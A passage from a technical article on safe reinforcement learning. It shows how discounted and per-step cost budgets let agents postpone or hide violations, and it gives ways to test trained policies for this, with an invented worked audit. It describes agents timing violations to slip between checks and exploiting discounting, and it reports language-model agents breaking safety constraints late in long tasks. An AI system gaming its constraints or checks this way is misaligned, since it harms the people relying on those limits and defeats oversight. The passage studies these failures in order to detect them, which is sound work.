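Lagrange multipliers are also less reliable for peak costs. In an ordinary CMDP, the best value of the Lagrangian problem equals the best value of the constrained problem under mild conditions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that the two can differ for peak costs, even with two states, so training with a multiplier may miss the best permitted policy. They instead minimise the larger of the negative reward divided by a constant β and the amount by which the predicted peak exceeds the limit. If β is at least 1/((1 − γ_c)ε),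 the excess is at most ε. For γ_c = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, β must be at least 10,000. Even this small tolerance permits some violations when b = 0, because a certain violation 459 steps away has a discounted value of only 0.0099 at the start.

### Turning the budget into a limit for each step

A budget can also set a limit on the next action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* describes a safety shield, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The shield divides the remaining undiscounted budget by the number of steps left:

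τ_t = z_t / (T − t).

The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It also multiplies the limit by a factor that falls in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the predicted cost of the proposed action is above τ_t, the shield replaces the action with a safer one.

The budget then holds on every run, provided that the cost predictions are correct and a permitted action always exists. As long as at least one step is left, τ_t is no larger than z_t, so no step can make the remaining budget negative. The paper's theorem unnecessarily assumes that the limits τ_t add up to no more than the original budget. With a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, the limits for an agent that incurs no cost add up to about 187, but the total cost still can't exceed 25.

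For graded costs, the shield prevents large early violations. The limit is 0.025 at step 0, but unused budget accumulates. Suppose each violation has a cost of 1 and traffic stays light. No violation is permitted until the limit reaches 1, at step 975. The agent can then violate at all 25 remaining steps, because each violation reduces the remaining budget by 1 and each step reduces the number of steps left by 1. If costs can be larger, the agent can instead save the whole budget for the last step and use it on one severe violation. A fixed maximum for each step, in addition to τ_t, would prevent this.

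The shield checks only the cost of the next action, so it can let the car that is heading for a wall enter an irrecoverable state. For the shield to prevent this, the cost must rise while the car still has time to brake.

In the experiments, the cost gave this kind of warning because it depended on how close a simulated car came to other vehicles. Across four driving tasks and four levels of changing traffic, the shield reduced the average collision rate of a trained agent from 8.2% to 0.7%. The reduction ranged from 84% at intersections to 96% on a racetrack. The agent sometimes drove closer to other vehicles with the shield than without it. According to the paper, this suggests that the shield was not simply enforcing large distances.

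The experiment compared the agent with and without a shield. The result supports checking actions before they happen, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the budget, since a shield with a fixed limit might have done as well.

### How the constraints compare

Changing how a constraint adds up costs doesn't change when those costs are measured, so every form in the table needs a separate remedy for violations between checks. Most also need a terminal cost or a terminal set to account for harm after the last step. The table describes each constraint without these additions.

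| Constraint | Late violations | Harm after the last step | Violations between checks | Other weakness or price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted expected budget | Count for little | Missed if the episode is cut off | Missed | Good runs offset bad ones |
| Undiscounted expected budget | Full weight | Missed | Missed | Good runs offset bad ones |
| Undiscounted budget on every run (Sauté RL with γ_c = 1, anytime constraints) | Full weight, but a finite penalty and discounted reward weaken it | Missed | Missed | May be impossible to satisfy, and exact solutions can be hard to compute |
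| Undiscounted stock with a discounted critic (UCP) | Full weight once incurred, less when predicted | Missed | Missed | Distant harm can become inevitable before the agent reacts |
| Average cost per step | Full weight if they continue | No last step in an endless process | Missed | Ignores any finite burst |
| Peak cost without discounting | Full weight | Missed | Missed | Ignores how often costs below the limit occur |
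| Peak cost with discounting, tested at the start | Count for little | Missed if the episode is cut off | Missed | Safe steps can hide a later violation |
| Per-step limit from the remaining budget | Full weight, but unspent budget collects at the end | Missed | Missed | Needs cost predictions and a permitted action at every step |

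## Testing a trained policy for hidden or postponed cost

A designer who inherits a trained policy can't change the constraint it was trained under, but can still test the policy for harm that the constraint missed. This requires a simulator that can run past its time limit and a log of the cost at every step, because episode totals don't show when the cost occurred.

### When the cost occurs

The simplest test is to run the policy for many episodes, plot the average cost at each step, and add up the costs twice, once with the training discount and once with γ_c = 1. If the policy exploits discounting, its cost rises late in the episode, and its discounted total is within the limit while its undiscounted total is not. At γ_c = 0.99 over 1,000 steps, if violations occur at a constant rate, the discounted total is one-tenth of the undiscounted total. A much smaller ratio means the violations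 come late.

Late violations can have other causes. Traffic may get heavier during an episode, small errors may carry a robot into unfamiliar states, or the critic may have underestimated cost near the time limit. Running the same task with a policy trained without discounting gives a baseline for how much of the late rise in violations comes from the task itself.

Episodes that end early also distort the plot. If the least safe runs crash by step 200, the average after that covers only the safer ones, so cost seems to fall. Early endings can also make the total cost appear to meet the limit. *OmniSafe* (2023), which describes the software library of that name, notes that some algorithms in its benchmark have a cost of exactly 25.00 because their episodes stop once the cost passes the set range.

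### After the last step

The tester can look for harm beyond the time limit by letting the simulator continue without a reset. A jump in cost just after the limit suggests that the policy postponed harm, like the car that finishes its episode 1 metre from the wall. A slow rise is harder to interpret, because the policy may be making more mistakes in situations that were absent from training. A clock reading past the limit can be one of these situations. If the tester sets the clock back to 0 at the time limit and the harm still follows, an unfamiliar clock reading did not cause it.

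Continuing the episode shows what the policy would do, but not whether the harm was still avoidable. To find that out, the tester hands the final state to a safe controller, which for the car is full braking. If the controller reaches a known safe set before any failure, the harm was avoidable. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* gives a safe arrival a discounted value, but running the controller is better than relying on a learned estimate of that value. At a discount factor of 0.99, arrival after 500 steps has a value of only 0.007, and a learned estimate could easily be too inaccurate to distinguish this from 0.

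If no safe controller exists yet, reinforcement learning can produce one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes methods that need only a black-box simulator, which returns the next state for a given state and action. If the controller avoids the harm, then the harm was avoidable, at least in the simulation, but these controllers are "best-effort", so the state may have been recoverable even when they fail.

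Discounting weakens some of these methods less than it weakens a cost budget. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* proves that lowering its discount factor can only shrink the set of states from which the target counts as safely reachable, so discounting can cause false alarms but not missed harm. Both that paper and *λ-Reachability* (2026) gradually raise the discount factor to 1 during training so the learned values approach the undiscounted ones.

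An episode can also end with a job unfinished. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses 40-step episodes and counts dirt that the agent has picked up but not delivered by the last step. This detects a policy that gets credit for picking up dirt without delivering it.

### Changing the clock

If the policy observes the step number, the tester can give it a false one. If late violations disappear when the step number is held at 0, and appear early when it starts at 900, then the violations depend on the step number and not only on traffic or battery charge.

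The clock is worth changing in both directions. A false reading creates combinations that the policy never saw in training, such as a full battery at step 900, and the unfamiliar input alone could raise the cost. It is much less likely to raise the cost in one direction and lower it in the other. If neither change has an effect, the policy may still be tracking time without the clock.

Discounting and time limits can both favour late violations. The clock test can't show which one caused them, but retraining can. The designer lengthens the training episodes from 1,000 to 1,500 steps and keeps the discount factor and discounted cost limit the same. The late violations should still start at about the same step if discounting caused them, but about 500 steps later if the time limit did.

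### Between the checks

The tester can look for violations between checks by replaying the same actions and reading the cost at every physics substep. The motion stays the same, so any extra unsafe time must have occurred between the original checks. The tester should compare seconds of unsafe time rather than counts of violations, because checking ten times as often would record about ten times as many violations for the same unsafe time. *safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark for robot control, reports the fraction of time that a controller spends in violation, which is also a suitable measure.

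Shifting the checks can reveal whether a policy times its violations to avoid them. Suppose a cart crosses the 0.2-metre strip 100 times at 3 metres per second, with checks every 0.1 seconds. If the crossings are randomly timed, the checks detect about 67 of them, however the checks are shifted. If the cart times every crossing to avoid the original checks, those detect none, but checks made 0.05 seconds later detect all 100.

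This pattern doesn't prove exploitation either. The agent changes its action only at the checks, so its motion may be synchronized with them anyway. For example, a walking robot's foot might always touch the ground 5 milliseconds after a new action. If a policy trained with cost measured at every substep shows the same pattern, the gaps between checks probably didn't cause it.

Using smaller physics steps tests whether the policy exploits errors in the simulator. The smaller steps also change the motion, and small differences can grow quickly when objects collide. Restarting each action from its recorded state keeps these differences from building up from one action to the next.

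### A worked audit

All the results in this audit are invented. A delivery cart has learned from 1,000-step episodes with ten decisions per second, γ_c = 0.99 and a discounted limit of 2.5. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) sets its limit at 0.025/(1 − γ), which is also 2.5 at γ = 0.99. The matching undiscounted limit is 25 violations per episode, or 2.5 seconds of unsafe time.

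The tester runs 100 episodes. On average, the cart violates the constraint on 1% of the first 200 steps, then on 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the steps in the next four blocks of 200.

| Measurement | Average per run | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost, steps 0 to 999 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Undiscounted cost, steps 0 to 999 | 76 | 25 |
| Undiscounted cost, steps 0 to 1,999 | 386 | 50 |
| Unsafe time at every substep, steps 0 to 999 | 10.4 s | 2.5 s |
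| Unsafe time at every substep, steps 0 to 1,999 | 51 s | 5 s |
| Undiscounted cost with the clock stuck at 0, steps 0 to 999 | 14 | 25 |

The cart passes its discounted limit only because its violations come late. The same 76 violations would give a discounted cost of 7.6 if they were spread evenly and 18.6 if they came in reverse order. The ordinary checks give an estimate of 7.6 seconds of unsafe time in the first 1,000 steps, which misses more than a quarter of the true 10.4 seconds.

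The tester also hands the cart to an emergency braking controller at the end of each episode. The controller fails to prevent a collision in 12 of 100 cases, compared with 1 of 100 when it takes over at step 500. The 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 20% and 0% to 5%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the violations disappear when the clock is stuck, so heavier traffic is an unlikely cause. But discounting, the time limit and a poor critic could each have made the cart depend on its clock. The designer would have to retrain the cart with longer episodes, and then with a different discount factor, to tell these causes apart.

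### Experiments that vary the discount

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a method with a learned safety filter on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Using discount factors of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, with ten random seeds each, did not significantly change the final return or the accumulated number of safety violations. However, that total could stay the same even if violations moved from early to late. Dropping the pole also normally earns no reward, so the agent would gain little by postponing it.

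*SafeDreamer* (2023) reports that the cost discount factor, γ_c, had a "substantial impact" on Sauté RL, and that a value of 0.999 performed better in Safety-Gymnasium tests where the cost limit was 2 instead of the usual 25. This may be partly because an unspent budget grows about 23,000-fold over 1,000 steps at γ_c = 0.99, but only 2.7-fold at 0.999. Still, better overall performance doesn't show that late violations became rarer.

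A higher discount factor can also make learning harder, which complicates these comparisons. *Recovery RL* (2020) plotted a critic's predictions of risk in navigation tasks. A higher factor extended the predicted risk further from the obstacles, which gave the agent more information about future violations. But too high a factor made safe states difficult to distinguish from unsafe ones.

*Episodically adapted network-based controllers* (2025) plots cost against time for several discount factors. With smaller factors, the best strategy reduced cost early in the episode instead of late. This is consistent with the arithmetic of discounting, but the controller was minimising cost, not maximising reward within a cost budget.

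Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, argue that discounted costs favour policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. They compared their algorithm, which uses average reward and average cost, with discounted algorithms at γ = 0.999, using five runs per task and 1,000-step tests. In a task where a four-legged robot gathers objects, their algorithm earned 41.1% more average reward than constrained policy optimization (CPO) while satisfying the constraint. But the algorithms differ in more than the discount, and at γ = 0.999 a cost at step 1,000 still has a weight of 0.37. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether agents exploit low weights on late costs.

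Estimation errors alone can be large enough to break a budget. CPO and similar algorithms predict how a policy update will change the cost, using formulas for an endless discounted task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* found that when the real budget was finite and undiscounted, the error in this prediction could exceed the change itself. Its algorithm estimates the undiscounted cost directly and gives its critic the step number. On a four-legged robot task, the algorithm violated the constraint in 6.4% of updates in safety-critical regions, compared with 24.6% for CPO. It also uses gradients from a differentiable simulator, so the improvement may not come only from removing the discount.

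### Longer tests and different control frequencies

Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, show how much test length can matter. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, using an algorithm that maximises discounted reward and a version of it that maximises average reward. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and averaged the results over ten seeds. In tests of up to 1,000 steps, the average-reward agent earned 50.1% more reward than the best discounted agent (discount factor 0.95). In tests of up to 10,000 steps, it earned 913% more.

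In ten long runs, the average-reward agent never fell, while the discounted agent fell every time, after a median of 452.5 steps and at most 4,806. In its best run, the discounted agent started faster but moved more erratically before it fell.

Harm that begins after step 1,000 therefore doesn't explain most of the wider gap. An agent that falls at step 450 earns the same in both tests, while one that stays upright can collect reward for ten times as long in the longer test. Discounting may have contributed to the falls. Training included a penalty of 100 points for falling, but with a discount factor of 0.95, a fall 100 steps away counts for only 0.6 points. Poor balance could also have caused the falls, and the agent gains nothing from falling. Zhang and Ross also trained agents with a limit on average speed, but they tested them for at most 1,000 steps and compared them only with an agent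 without the limit.

Evidence about control frequency is less direct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) acknowledges that its method needs a high control frequency because its derivation assumes continuous time. Its experiments used 100 decisions per second in one robot environment and 50 in another, but the tasks also differed, so the results don't isolate the effect of frequency. Bahati and colleagues varied the sampling rate, but for a controller they had designed rather than a learned policy.

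A fair comparison of decision frequencies would have to keep the discount and the budget the same in real time. If the designer doubles the number of decisions per second and leaves γ_c at 0.99, costs lose weight twice as fast, so the experiment changes the discount as well as the frequency. Changing γ_c to about 0.995 corrects this.

### Late violations without a discounted budget

Language-model agents carry out long tasks by generating text and using software tools, and some of their late violations are unrelated to discounting. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that break a safety constraint many turns after receiving it, even though nobody is trying to mislead them. It reports a rate of 11.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

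Such an agent may have overlooked the constraint. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) notes that by the time a robot arm nears an obstacle, an instruction from the start of the task can be tens of thousands of tokens back. Language models use such distant instructions less reliably. A tester can repeat the constraint shortly before the risky step. If the violation then disappears, oversight is a better explanation than an incentive to wait.

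Long runs can also go wrong for other reasons. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes tests in which language models managed a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that broke down, and these rarely recovered, but the breakdowns were not clearly connected to how full the model's context window was.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) models how risk accumulates, using 357 recorded runs on 40 tasks. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even mild risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance stayed below 5%. The model also predicts that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation, but this follows from its assumption that accumulated risk never falls.

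Even a constant risk produces late violations. With a 1% chance of a violation at every step, 63% of runs include one by step 100, even though the policy gains nothing by delaying it. The cumulative share of runs with a violation therefore rises over time even when the risk per step doesn't. To check whether the risk itself is rising, a tester can plot the chance of a violation at each step among runs that haven't had one yet.

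### An experiment to isolate postponement

None of these experiments distinguishes postponement that the constraint rewards from ordinary learning error. Doing so would require a task with a known best schedule, such as the earlier example of an agent that can refrain or violate at every step.

Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, the agent observes the step number, and the discounted limit is 2.5 at γ_c = 0.99. As calculated earlier, the best policy starts violating at about step 367 if γ_r = 0.999, but violates early and then stops if γ_r = 0.95. A critic that underestimates cost could also cause late violations, but there is no obvious reason why changing γ_r would then reverse their timing. A tester could also raise γ_c to 0.995 and the limit to 5. With γ_r = 0.999, an agent that exploits the discount should then start violating at about step 689 instead of 367.

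Half of the agents should learn a cost critic as usual, and the other half should receive exact cost predictions calculated from the task's rules. If agents with exact predictions still commit violations late in an episode while meeting their discounted limit, the constraint is the cause. If only agents with learned critics commit late violations, and they exceed the discounted limit, learning error is the better explanation.

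The training code must also include the factor γ_c^t, which most policy-gradient code leaves out. Running the experiment with and without it would show whether the omission keeps agents from exploiting the loophole.

If no agent postpones its violations, the learners may have failed to discover the best schedule. Training some agents from a policy that already follows that schedule would test this. If they keep it at γ_r = 0.999 but abandon it at γ_r = 0.95, the incentive to postpone exists, and the other agents failed to find the schedule by exploration.
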